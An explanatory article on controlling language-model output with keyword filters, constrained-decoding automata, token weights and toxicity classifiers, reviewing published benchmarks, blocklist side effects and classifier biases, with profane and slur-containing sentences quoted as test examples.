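# Steering Language Models with Keyword Filters and Semantic Classifiers

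## Two kinds of constraint on generated text

Steering a language model means changing what it writes during generation, without retraining it. A company might do this to keep a chatbot civil, or a novelist to keep a story cheerful. Two common tools are keyword filters, which block or remove text containing words on a list, and semantic classifiers, which score a whole passage for a property such as toxicity, sentiment or topic. A classifier is usually a second, smaller neural network, and the operator uses its score to decide what the model may write. The choice between the two tools depends on the requirement.

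### How a model writes, and where a control can act

A language model produces one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it takes the prefix, meaning the text so far, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. For a prompt $x$ and a text $y$ of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole text is the product of the steps:

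$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$.

Decoding is the procedure that turns these distributions into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Beam search keeps several prefixes and extends the most probable ones. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Nucleus sampling, a popular variant, first discards the improbable tail, for example by keeping only the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues explain in their survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) that greedy decoding can get stuck in repetition, while plain sampling occasionally picks a token that makes no sense.

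A control can act on the next token by changing the distribution before the decoder draws from it. The simplest such control sets the probability of a banned token to zero and rescales the rest. A control can also act on the unfinished text by scoring prefixes according to how they seem likely to continue, or on the finished output by accepting, rejecting or ranking complete texts. Best-of-N, the standard example of ranking, generates N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score.

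The choice often depends on how much access users have to the model. They can freely change the next-token distribution only if they can see it, and Welleck and colleagues note that commercial interfaces increasingly hide it, though many let users ban particular tokens or make them less likely. Anyone who can call the model can filter finished outputs, but this wastes the computation used to generate rejected text.

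### Lexical constraints

A lexical constraint is a rule about which words or token sequences may appear. Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, define it through the tokens that it permits at each position. If $\beta$ is the rule, a token is admissible at position $i$ when at least one way of finishing the text still satisfies $\beta$:

$$\exists\, y_{>i} \ \text{ such that } \ \beta(y_{1:i},\, y_{>i}) \ \text{ holds}$$

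One of their examples forbids the sequence "full", "of", "sh!t". The model can still use "full" and "of" anywhere, and "sh!t" is blocked only in the step right after "full of". To enforce this, a program only needs to track whether the text currently ends in "full", in "full of", or in neither. Rules can also require words. Welleck and colleagues give the example of a text that must contain "food" or "foods" and also "table" or "tables".

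Ahmed and colleagues put formal grammars, such as the rules that make computer code valid, in the same category, while Welleck and colleagues class them separately as "structural" constraints. In either case, a program can check the rule exactly. But such rules are limited in what they can express. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes decoding constraints of this kind as controlling "form but not content".

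### Non-lexical constraints

The other kind, a non-lexical or semantic constraint, is a requirement on the passage as a whole that no list of words defines. Ahmed and colleagues illustrate it with the sentence "he's got some attitude!", whose snide tone comes from the combination of words rather than any single one. "Attitude" is harmless in "a good attitude", and "some attitude" is harmless in "some attitude surveys".

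Without a list, something else has to define the constraint, and in practice that is a verifier: a function, here usually a trained classifier, that takes a complete text and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how well the text meets the requirement. The natural shortcut would be to break this score into one weight per token. The verifier's score for a text would then be

$$\phi(y) = \prod_{i=1}^{T} w(y_i)$$

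with $w$ a fixed number for each vocabulary item. Under this formula "attitude" costs the same in every sentence, so a weight low enough to catch the sneer also penalises the compliment.

In *TRACE Back from the Future*, Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) measured how much accuracy is lost by scoring a property token by token. They fitted a per-token classifier and an ordinary neural classifier to the same reference scores. On toxicity, the per-token classifier had a cross-entropy error of 0.386, against 0.007 for the neural one. On political content the errors were 0.0064 and 0.0003, a much smaller gap in absolute terms, perhaps because political writing has a more distinctive vocabulary. Some properties are therefore harder than others to approximate with per-token scores. Even a rough approximation can be useful, since Weng and colleagues steered text effectively by combining the per-token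 classifier with a model of likely continuations.

Both kinds of constraint fit one formula, which Welleck and colleagues use for controlled generation in general:

$$q(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\, c(y)$$

The target $q$ is the model's distribution, reweighted by a criterion $c$. For a lexical rule, $c(y)$ is 1 if the text obeys the rule and 0 if it doesn't. For a semantic constraint, $c(y)$ is the verifier's score. The verifier scores finished text, but the decoder must choose each token before the text is complete. Calculating exactly how a candidate token affects the final score would require averaging over every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens left to write, there are about $10^{94}$ continuations. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, call the exact calculation intractable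 for standard language models, so practical methods estimate it.

Lexical rules share part of this problem. Checking whether a sentence can still end in "love" is trivial, but computing the probability of that ending requires the same intractable sum, as Ahmed and colleagues point out. The advantage of a lexical rule is that a filter can enforce it without knowing the probability.

### Four test sentences

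Suppose an operator wants to stop a model from being abusive and has a typical list of swearwords that includes "shit" and "bitch". The following four sentences show what the list does.

| Name | Sentence | Should it pass? | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veiled insult | "I've met houseplants with more to say than you." | No | Passes it |
| Friendly swearing | "Holy shit, you passed! I'm so proud of you." | Yes | Blocks it |
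| Condemned quotation | "Calling her a 'stupid bitch' was cruel, and he owes her an apology." | Yes | Blocks it |
| Neutral mention | "My neighbour is a gay man who teaches chemistry." | Yes | Passes it |

The list gets only the neutral mention right out of the four examples, and it would get that wrong too if someone added "gay" to catch homophobic abuse. Editing the list mostly replaces some errors with others. Removing "shit" lets the congratulations through, but also "you piece of shit". Adding the phrase "houseplants with more to say" catches the veiled insult only in that exact wording, so the same insult about goldfish would still get through.

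If the operator runs a service for small children and the requirement is "no swearwords", blocking friendly swearing is correct. The errors appear when the operator uses the list to enforce a different requirement, "no abuse".

The effect of blocking also depends on when the filter is applied. A filter on finished outputs discards the condemned quotation altogether. If the filter instead checks each token, the model replaces "bitch" with another word and continues, so the sentence remains but the quotation is no longer accurate.

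The categories come from *HateCheck*, a test suite for hate-speech detectors by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020). They chose their tests partly through interviews with staff of organisations that work on online hate. One interviewee complained that when people quote an abuser to call him out, "that will get picked up by the system". But *HateCheck* tests for hate, which Röttger and colleagues define as abuse aimed at a protected group. By that definition the veiled insult isn't hateful, since it targets one person for being dull. The correct label for a sentence therefore depends on which property the operator has in mind. In most research on steering, that property is toxicity.

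### Toxicity as a number

In this research, "toxicity" usually means whatever Perspective API measures. Perspective is a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, and is shutting down at the end of December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It began as a tool for comment sections. Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, describes publishers who had closed their comments because sorting out the abuse took too much money and labour.

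Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Both the definition and the score, which runs from 0 to 1, concern the comment's effect on readers. According to the service's documentation, as quoted in a question on GitHub, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. A high score therefore reflects agreement among readers that a comment is toxic, but indicates little about how vicious it is. Perspective has a separate attribute for severe toxicity, along with others for insults, profanity, threats and attacks on identity.

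The score comes from a classifier that Jigsaw trained on human-labeled comments. Jigsaw trained the 2020 version on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes its successor, a single multilingual model that works on raw bytes instead of a fixed vocabulary, which helps with misspellings and emojis.

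The standard benchmark for steering away from toxicity, *RealToxicityPrompts*, relies on Perspective throughout. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took sentences from a large collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to, scored them with Perspective, and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. They cut each of the 100,000 sentences in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as a prompt for a language model to continue. Roughly 22,000 of the prompts scored at least 0.5 and were classed as toxic. The rest are more interesting, because they show what a model does when the prompt isn't toxic.

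For each prompt the model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and Perspective scores every one. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score of continuation $j$ for prompt $i$, and $P$ the number of prompts. The benchmark has two metrics:

$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \max_{j \le 25} s_{ij}$$

$$\text{toxicity probability} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\max_{j \le 25} s_{ij} \ge 0.5\right]$$

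Expected maximum toxicity is the score of the worst continuation, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation was toxic. On the non-toxic prompts, GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48. GPT-3, which was much larger, scored 0.52 and 0.50.

Both metrics depend only on the most toxic of 25 continuations per prompt, so a toxicity probability of 0.48 does not mean that half of what GPT-2 wrote was toxic. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, a 2.6% chance would produce a score of 0.48, and the same model would score about 0.23 with 10 continuations per prompt. Ahmed and colleagues report metrics with the same names but use 10 continuations per prompt and a different classifier, so their numbers can't be compared with those of Gehman and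 colleagues.

Perspective is also a source of error. Gehman and colleagues compared its scores with their own judgements and found 88% agreement on 100 web documents, but 80% on 100 texts from GPT-2. The correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.65. The samples were small, and three of the paper's authors judged them. Still, the drop matters because the benchmark uses Perspective to score text from models.

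The scores also change over time, because Jigsaw updates the classifier. When Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the same benchmark prompts in February 2023, the number classified as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). A toxicity figure is therefore hard to interpret without the date of scoring.

### Perplexity

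A model that answers every prompt with "the the the" will have excellent toxicity scores. Researchers therefore also report some measure of whether the steered text is still decent prose, and the usual one is perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a language model:

$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

If the scoring model gave one token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, the perplexity of the pair would be 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Lower values mean more predictable text. The scoring model is normally larger than the model under test. Weng and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, and Ahmed and colleagues used Llama-3-70B. Perplexities from different scoring models aren't comparable.

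Perplexity is only a rough measure of fluency, because repetitive text is highly predictable and therefore scores well. In the toxicity experiment of Ahmed and colleagues, ordinary sampling from a small Llama model gave a perplexity of 12.18. Beam search gave 8.00, the best score of any method they tried, but its outputs were degenerate and repetitive. To deal with this, Weng and colleagues use the unsteered model's perplexity as the reference point, 25.57 for GPT-2 Large on their prompts. They treat much lower values as a warning sign, especially when the text also contains fewer distinct two- and three-token sequences.

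## What a keyword filter can and cannot enforce

A keyword filter can guarantee that a given string never appears in a model's output, but it can't guarantee that the idea behind the string is absent, because the model can often express it in other words. The filter's effectiveness therefore depends on how closely the unwanted property is tied to the words on the list.

### Banning tokens, words and phrases

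Before a language model has probabilities, it has a raw score for each token $v$, called a logit and written $z_v$. A function called softmax converts the logits into the next-token distribution:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

To ban a token, the decoder replaces its logit with $-\infty$, so softmax gives it zero probability and rescales the other probabilities to sum to 1. If the banned token had a probability of 0.2, every other token becomes 1.25 times as likely.

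Filtering is more complicated when a word spans several tokens. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic". Banning the first token also blocks "cat" and every other word that starts with it. The filter that Gehman and colleagues built for GPT-2 avoids this by storing each banned word as a sequence of tokens and blocking only the token that would complete the sequence. The model can still produce "cat", and "atonic" is blocked only right after it. The same method works for multi-word phrases.

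Such a filter can still miss a word, because the same text can have many tokenisations, as *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (Koo, Liu and He, 2024) points out. If the vocabulary also contains "c" and "at", the model can write "catatonic" as "c", "at", "atonic", and a filter that watches for "cat" followed by "atonic" will miss it. Models usually stick to the standard split, so this may seldom matter in practice, but the filter can't guarantee that it will block the word.

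### Compiling a rule into an automaton

Koo and colleagues at Google DeepMind solve this problem with a finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. For a ban on "catatonic", the state only has to record how many letters from the start of the word the text currently ends with. That number runs from 0 to 8, and the automaton forbids any step that would make it 9.

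The rule applies to letters, but the model produces tokens, so Koo and colleagues build a transducer that converts each token into its letters. They combine it with the letter-by-letter automaton to get a single automaton that reads tokens directly. The result is the same as running each token's letters through the original automaton from every state and recording where they lead. From state 3, where the text ends in "cat", the token "atonic" would complete the banned word, so the combined automaton has no such step. The same token is allowed from state 0. These rules apply whether the model reached state 3 through the token "cat" or through "c" and "at".

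At each step of generation, the decoder looks up which tokens the automaton's current state permits, sets all other logits to $-\infty$, samples a token and moves to the next state. Koo and colleagues prove that every token sequence the automaton accepts spells out text that the original rule permits. The method works for any rule that a regular expression can describe and, with added memory for nested brackets, for the syntax of most programming languages. Compiling a rule into an automaton is about 7,000 times faster than in an earlier system.

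A ban leaves almost every token legal in almost every state, and vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens, so a table of all the legal steps gets very large. Koo and colleagues handle such cases by precomputing masks of permitted tokens.

### Side effects on the rest of the text

Suppose an operator bans "cat" as a whole word but allows "catalogue". Once the model has written "She fed the cat", the automaton has to block spaces, punctuation and the end of the text. The model can then continue only by extending "cat" into a longer word, perhaps "caterpillar", which satisfies the rule but makes the sentence odd.

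*Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2024) describes the general problem with token-by-token masking, which it calls "myopic". Ideally, the decoder would remove the rule-breaking texts from the model's distribution over whole texts and rescale once. Masking rescales at every token, which gives a different result. Suppose a model continues "He's" with "full of" half the time and "tired" the other half. After "full of", it writes a banned word 90% of the time and "ideas" 10% of the time. "Full of ideas" then has a probability of 0.05, and all the allowed texts together have 0.55, so "full of ideas" should make up 9% of the output. Under masking it makes up 50%, because the decoder still chooses "full of" half the time and can then only write "ideas".

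Since the ideal distribution is intractable to compute, Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck approximate it. They sample a sentence without applying the rule, generate similar sentences that obey it, and resample those in proportion to the original model's probabilities. In their example, "He's full of sh!t" becomes "He's full time employed". They report that banning a list of toxic expressions this way reduced toxicity more than earlier approaches did.

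A cheaper repair is to let the model finish the banned phrase and then go back. Paech and colleagues built such a sampler to remove the clichés of machine-written fiction. (In stories by one Gemma model, the name "Elara" turned up about 85,000 times as often as in human text.) When a listed phrase appears, the sampler returns to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again:

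$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \cdot 10^{-10s}$$

The operator sets the strength $s$ between 0 and 1. Below 1, a banned phrase can still appear if the alternatives are poor enough, so a user who asks for an essay about tapestries gets the word "tapestry". This gives up the guarantee that banned phrases never appear, but it improves the prose. With 8,000 banned patterns, ordinary token banning lowered the writing score, graded by GPT-5, to 28 out of 100, with broken grammar and heavy repetition. The backtracking sampler removed all the patterns and scored slightly above the unfiltered model, but it cut generation speed by 69% to 96%, depending on the length of the list.

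Bans that cover related word forms can also block many unrelated words. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), Candussio, Padovani and colleagues had models play the Italian version of Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using certain forbidden words. One of their filters masked every token that shared a beginning with a forbidden word or its stem. On one card, the forbidden list included the phrase "per la miseria", roughly "good grief". Because "per" and "la" are also the Italian for "for" and "the", the filter masked 2,171 tokens, including the start of "larghezza" (width). It masked an average of 469 tokens per card, out of a vocabulary of 262,145. A backtracking version, which checked each word only after the model had completed it, did not block "per" or "la".

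### When a list is the right choice

A keyword filter is worth the trouble when the requirement is about strings. A company may need to keep the name of an unreleased product out of its chatbot's answers, or a program may need output that it can parse as valid JSON, a common data format. In these cases, a rule can check exactly what is required. The operator can also audit the rule, which is hard to do with a neural classifier. Anyone can read the list, trace a blocked output to the entry that blocked it, and search old logs for violations.

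Instructions in a prompt are less dependable than a filter. When Candussio and colleagues only told OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b which words to avoid, with reasoning switched off, it used one of them in 16% of its descriptions. Either filter reduced this to zero. With reasoning switched on, the instructions alone reduced it to 1%, which may still be too high if the word is a product name that must not leak.

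Automata can also require text instead of forbidding it. Koo and colleagues include a rule that restricts the model to substrings of a given document. An operator could use this to make quotations exact or to keep the model from inventing names.

Secrets are hard to protect with a keyword filter. A filter that blocks an access key can miss the same key written in reverse or with a space after every character, because those are different strings. Paech and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which models got around bans with small spelling changes and closely related word forms. A filter is a sensible backstop, but it is safer not to give the model secrets at all.

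### Harm without the listed words

The game Taboo is a useful test of how much meaning gets past a word ban, because it forbids the most obvious words for an idea. Candussio and colleagues asked eight people to guess the target words from models' descriptions. They guessed correctly 38% of the time when a filter had blocked the forbidden words, and 23% of the time when the models had only been instructed to avoid them. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the filter pushed the models towards more precise paraphrases, whereas instructions made them vague. The study is small, and people did far better with descriptions by other people (85% to 95%), but a good part of the meaning still got through the filters. Similarly, a model asked for an insult under a ban on swearwords can still convey much of it in other words.

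The lists also had gaps. They omitted the target word itself, although using it loses the game. With reasoning off, gpt-oss-20b used it in 17.5% of its filtered descriptions, compared with 12.9% when no words were forbidden. About 6% of the filtered descriptions switched to another language, which never happened with instructions alone.

A keyword filter that lists only ordinary spellings also misses censored ones. In one example published by Gehman and colleagues, a model called CTRL continued "someone being an" with "a——". Perspective gave that continuation a toxicity score of only 0.084, so a classifier can miss censored spellings too.

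### Harmless text with the listed words

The best evidence on the opposite error comes from a filter on training data. C4 (Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus) is a collection of English web pages that Google researchers used to train the T5 language model. They removed every page that contained any entry on a public list called "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words". The list's compilers originally wanted to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, where a needless block does very little harm.

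*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared the corpus with a version rebuilt without this step. The list removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%, but 21% of the text. The removed pages were therefore more than three times as long on average as those that stayed, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

When a sample of 100,000 pages removed by the filter was sorted into 50 clusters by vocabulary, only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The remaining 69% is not an error rate, because some of those pages may well have been offensive in other ways. But the filter also removed legislative debates about same-sex marriage, possibly only because "sex" is on its list.

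Among identity terms, words for sexual orientation were most strongly associated with removal. Dodge and colleagues read 50 of the removed pages that mentioned "gay" or "lesbian", and judged 36% of the "gay" pages and 22% of the "lesbian" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual. By that count, most of these removals were correct, but the list also removed ordinary writing about gay people.

The differences between dialects were larger. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model, trained on tweets and census data, to estimate the dialect of each page:

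| Estimated dialect | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Part of the gap could come from the measurement, since swearing may make the model more likely to classify a page as African American English. But there is also reason to expect a gap, because the list includes slurs that some Black speakers have reclaimed, and a word list blocks them no matter who is speaking. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to clean web data.

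These percentages don't apply to filtering during generation, where the filter blocks only the listed word instead of removing a whole page. The choice of words is the same, though, because Gehman and colleagues used this list as their filter for GPT-2.

### The GPT-2 comparison

In 2020, Gehman and colleagues used their *RealToxicityPrompts* benchmark to test several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. The models are long obsolete, but few experiments have compared a word list and a classifier so directly. The figures are toxicity probabilities, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

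| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Continuations per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without steering | 0.88 | 0.48 | 25 |
| Word filter | 0.81 | 0.43 | 25 |
| VOCAB-SHIFT (learned token weights) | 0.80 | 0.39 | 25 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.59 | 0.23 | 25 |
| PPLM | 0.49 | 0.17 | 10 |

PPLM steers by adjusting the model's internal state with the gradients of a toxicity classifier.

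The word filter did little to reduce toxicity. If every continuation carried the same independent risk of being toxic, the filter would lower the share of toxic continuations on toxic prompts from 8.1% to 6.4%. Roughly four fifths of the continuations that Perspective classed as toxic would remain, even with every word on the list blocked.

PPLM's far better result is not directly comparable with the others, as the last column of the table shows. PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, against 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2, so Gehman and colleagues sampled only 10 PPLM continuations per prompt. Sampling fewer continuations by itself lowers the toxicity probability.

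It is possible to work out how much this could matter. Let $x_i$ be the probability that prompt $i$ produces no toxic continuation in 10 draws. In 25 independent draws, that probability becomes $x_i^{2.5}$. The average of $x_i$ over the toxic prompts is $1 - 0.49 = 0.51$. Because $x^{2.5}$ is a convex function, the average of $x_i^{2.5}$ can't be lower than $0.51^{2.5}$, and so

$$\text{toxicity probability over 25 draws} \;\le\; 1 - 0.51^{2.5} \approx 0.81$$

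On toxic prompts, PPLM would match the word filter's score if all prompts were equally risky. If each prompt produced toxic text either always or never, PPLM's score would stay at 0.49. Real prompts differ a good deal in risk, so the true score is probably somewhere in between, but the published numbers don't show whether PPLM beat the word filter by a lot or not at all. On non-toxic prompts, the same calculation gives PPLM at most 0.37, which is below the word filter's 0.43 and just below VOCAB-SHIFT's 0.39, so it keeps some advantage there.

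The appendix lists further differences. The PPLM runs covered 10,000 prompts instead of 100,000 and used a larger version of GPT-2. The difference in size hardly matters, since the two versions had almost identical toxicity without steering. PPLM also drew each token from the 10 most probable, while the other methods used nucleus sampling with a cutoff of 90%. This is a bigger concern, because restricting the choice to 10 tokens could reduce toxicity by itself, and the comparison includes no unsteered model with that restriction. The later DExperts paper reports directly comparable figures for PPLM.

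### Weighted vocabularies

An option between a ban and a classifier is to give every token a weight, making some words less likely without excluding them. VOCAB-SHIFT in the table above is an early version. Gehman and colleagues used documents from the two ends of Perspective's toxicity scale to learn how strongly each token in GPT-2's vocabulary is associated with toxic or non-toxic text. During generation, they multiplied these weights by 3 and added them to the logits. VOCAB-SHIFT performed only slightly better than the ban.

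A recent method called SWAI gets more out of the same idea. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, train nothing and simply count tokens in labelled text. Let $c_r(v)$ be the number of times token $v$ occurs in texts with the target property $r$, and $N_r$ the total number of tokens in those texts. The symbols $c_{\neg r}(v)$ and $N_{\neg r}$ stand for the same counts in all other texts. Apart from a small smoothing term, the token's score is a difference of log-odds:

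$$s_r(v) = \ln\frac{c_r(v)}{N_r - c_r(v)} - \ln\frac{c_{\neg r}(v)}{N_{\neg r} - c_{\neg r}(v)}$$

Rare words can get extreme scores by chance, so An and colleagues divide by an estimate of the standard error:

$$z_r(v) = \frac{s_r(v)}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{c_r(v)} + \dfrac{1}{c_{\neg r}(v)}}}$$

Suppose "please" occurs 200 times in 100,000 tokens of polite text and 50 times in 100,000 tokens of other text. Its log-odds score is about 1.39 and its $z$ about 8.8. A word that occurs 4 times in the polite text and once in the other text has the same log-odds score but a $z$ of only 1.2.

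At each step of generation, SWAI takes the model's 100 most probable tokens, picks the 50 with the highest $z$, and adds 1.5 to their logits. This multiplies their odds against the other tokens by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. If the 50 boosted tokens had 50% of the probability before, they have 82% afterwards. The restriction to 100 candidates keeps "please" from appearing where the model assigns it almost no probability. Accuracy on reading level was 65% with a boost of 1.0, rose to 85% at 1.5, and fell at higher values.

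An and colleagues tested the method on Llama models and used GPT-4o to judge whether each text had the intended property. DExperts, one of their comparison methods, steers using two additional trained language models.

| Property | Prompting | DExperts | SWAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading level (three classes) | 37.1% | 35.1% | 84.5% |
| Politeness (three classes) | 56.7% | 68.8% | 77.2% |
| Toxicity (two classes) | 50.3% | 76.9% | 78.3% |

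The prompting column is a weak baseline because these were base models, not trained to follow instructions. A modern chat model would very likely do better when asked for simple English. An and colleagues found stronger evidence that the word counts are responsible for the results by corrupting only the table of scores. Shuffling the scores among the tokens lowered accuracy by 25 to 46 percentage points. Replacing the elementary table with the one for advanced text lowered accuracy on elementary text from 91.7% to 9.5%.

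Reading level seems to depend heavily on individual tokens, including punctuation. The full stop is the second-strongest marker of elementary text, and the comma is among the strongest markers of advanced text. By favouring full stops, the method shortens sentences as well as simplifying words. Human raters mostly agreed with GPT-4o. Three of them, using the same definitions as GPT-4o, identified the intended level for 78% of elementary, 63% of intermediate and 73% of advanced texts, compared with 33% for guessing.

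The politeness result is harder to interpret. The strongest polite tokens include "Thanks", "help" and "please", and the instructions to GPT-4o listed gratitude and "please" as cues to look for. They also told it not to infer sarcasm or hostility unless the wording made it explicit, so a snide remark like "he's got some attitude!" may have counted as neutral. The 77% shows that token weights can produce the conventional markers of politeness, but without human ratings, we don't know whether readers would find the texts polite. The steered text also had a higher perplexity than the prompted text (25.9 against 18.6).

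The word counts did worst on toxicity. The test included steering both towards and away from toxic text, and SWAI's recall was only 38%, meaning that most of the texts that were supposed to be toxic weren't. DExperts reached 58% and had the better overall F1 score, which combines recall with precision. This fits Weng and colleagues' finding that per-token scores approximate toxicity poorly.

The toxicity table also repeats the blocklist's mistakes in a milder form. Its 50 strongest toxic tokens include "you", the quotation mark, "black" and "woman", and its strongest non-toxic ones include "government" and "company". These words reflect what toxic and non-toxic web pages tend to be about. An operator can spot "woman" in the table and remove it, but other entries can't be judged by reading them. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) describes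 token weights learned to improve a model's answers to mathematics problems. The suppressed tokens include "ime" and "reet", fragments of words like "time" and "street", and their weights reflect the statistics of the words that contain them.

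## Testing what a classifier responds to before using it

The main reason to use a neural classifier is that it can score a word like "woman" differently depending on the words around it, while a token weight is the same in every sentence. Whether a particular classifier does this depends on its training examples, and some widely used ones react to certain words much as a blocklist would. An operator should therefore test a classifier before using it to control what a model writes.

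### How a classifier learns from labels

To build a toxicity classifier, developers collect passages, often online comments, and ask people to label each one as toxic or not. For a sentiment classifier, the labels are positive and negative. The developers then train a neural network to predict the labels. The network turns every token into a list of numbers and repeatedly updates each list with information from the other tokens. After these updates, "bitch" has one representation in a direct insult and another in a sentence that goes on to call the insult cruel. The network combines the lists into a single vector $h(x)$ for the passage $x$, and a last step converts this vector into a score between 0 and 1:

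$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h(x) + b)}}$$

Training sets the weights $w$, the offset $b$ and the rest of the network to minimise the cross-entropy loss over $n$ labelled passages:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \ln s(x_i) + (1-y_i)\ln\big(1-s(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the annotators called passage $i$ toxic and 0 if they didn't. A toxic passage that scores 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one that scores 0.1 adds 2.3.

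With enough suitable examples, such a network can get all four of the earlier test sentences right. It can learn that "holy shit" followed by "you passed!" is friendly, and that a comparison with houseplants is an insult. But any pattern that predicts the labels lowers the loss, even if it has nothing to do with abuse. Suppose 1,000 of the training comments contain the word "gay", and 700 of those are abusive. A network that can't otherwise tell these comments apart minimises its loss by scoring each one 0.7. It will then also give 0.7 to "My neighbour is a gay man who teaches chemistry."

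Jigsaw ran into this problem with Perspective, which scored "I am a gay man" as toxic in the company's own early evaluations (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, *Bye Bye Perspective API*, 2026). Jigsaw published the failure and ran a public competition to fix it. The problem also affects models that can explain their decisions. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), two older models that read both images and text, LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku, classed a harmless meme as hateful, citing the word "Jewish" in their explanations.

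Dialect can mislead a classifier in the same way, if annotators misread it or if it appears in the training data mostly in hostile exchanges. Hartmann and colleagues cite several studies in which Perspective flagged African American English disproportionately. Outsiders can measure this bias but can't trace its cause because Jigsaw hasn't documented who the annotators were. A language model steered with a biased classifier can pick up the same bias.

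Developers normally test a classifier on labelled data set aside from training, but this can hide these problems because a shortcut that works on the training data will also work on test data from the same source. Röttger and colleagues trained two copies of a network called BERT on different collections of tweets. The copies scored nearly the same on held-out tweets from their own collections (macro F1 of 70.8 and 70.3), but on matched test sentences about disabled people, one was 71% accurate and the other 37%.

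### Writing down the property

An audit starts with a written definition of what the classifier should detect, including decisions on borderline cases. The operator in the earlier example wants to prevent abuse, so the definition should state whether friendly swearing is acceptable and whether an insult without swearwords counts as abuse.

The next step is to compare this definition with the labels the classifier learned from. Perspective's public definition requires a comment to be rude or unreasonable and also likely to drive someone away, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions let annotators apply the label if either condition held. The documentation for Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". An operator can predict from this warning that Detoxify will wrongly score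 "Holy shit, you passed!" as toxic.

A mismatch between the two definitions can make a classifier nearly useless. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress that compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of political incivility. The best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of flagged texts that really violate the definition, with recall $R$, the share of violating texts that the classifier flags:

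$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.33 would mean that two thirds of the flags were wrong and that the classifier missed two thirds of the uncivil tweets. The result shows that a toxicity score is a poor substitute for a measure of incivility. Perspective may be better at detecting toxicity itself, because politicians can be uncivil in polite language.

People also apply the same definition differently. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) gave five trained annotators Perspective's definition and the same 1,000 tweets. One annotator marked 12 tweets as toxic and another marked 103. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had experienced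 harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. It is therefore worth having several people, ideally including some whom the filter is meant to protect, label a few hundred texts. If they often disagree, the definition probably needs work, and no classifier can match all of them.

### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair consists of two texts that differ in only a few words. In some pairs the small change should reverse the decision, and in others it should make no difference. An operator can write them by hand:

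| What the pair tests | First text | Second text | Right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "You deserve to suffer." | "You don't deserve to suffer." | Block only the first |
| Quotation | "She's a stupid bitch." | "Calling her a 'stupid bitch' was cruel." | Block only the first |
| Implicit insult | "I've met houseplants with more to say than you." | "I've met houseplants with more leaves than this one." | Block only the first |
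| Identity term | "My neighbour is a gay man." | "My neighbour is a tall man." | Pass both |

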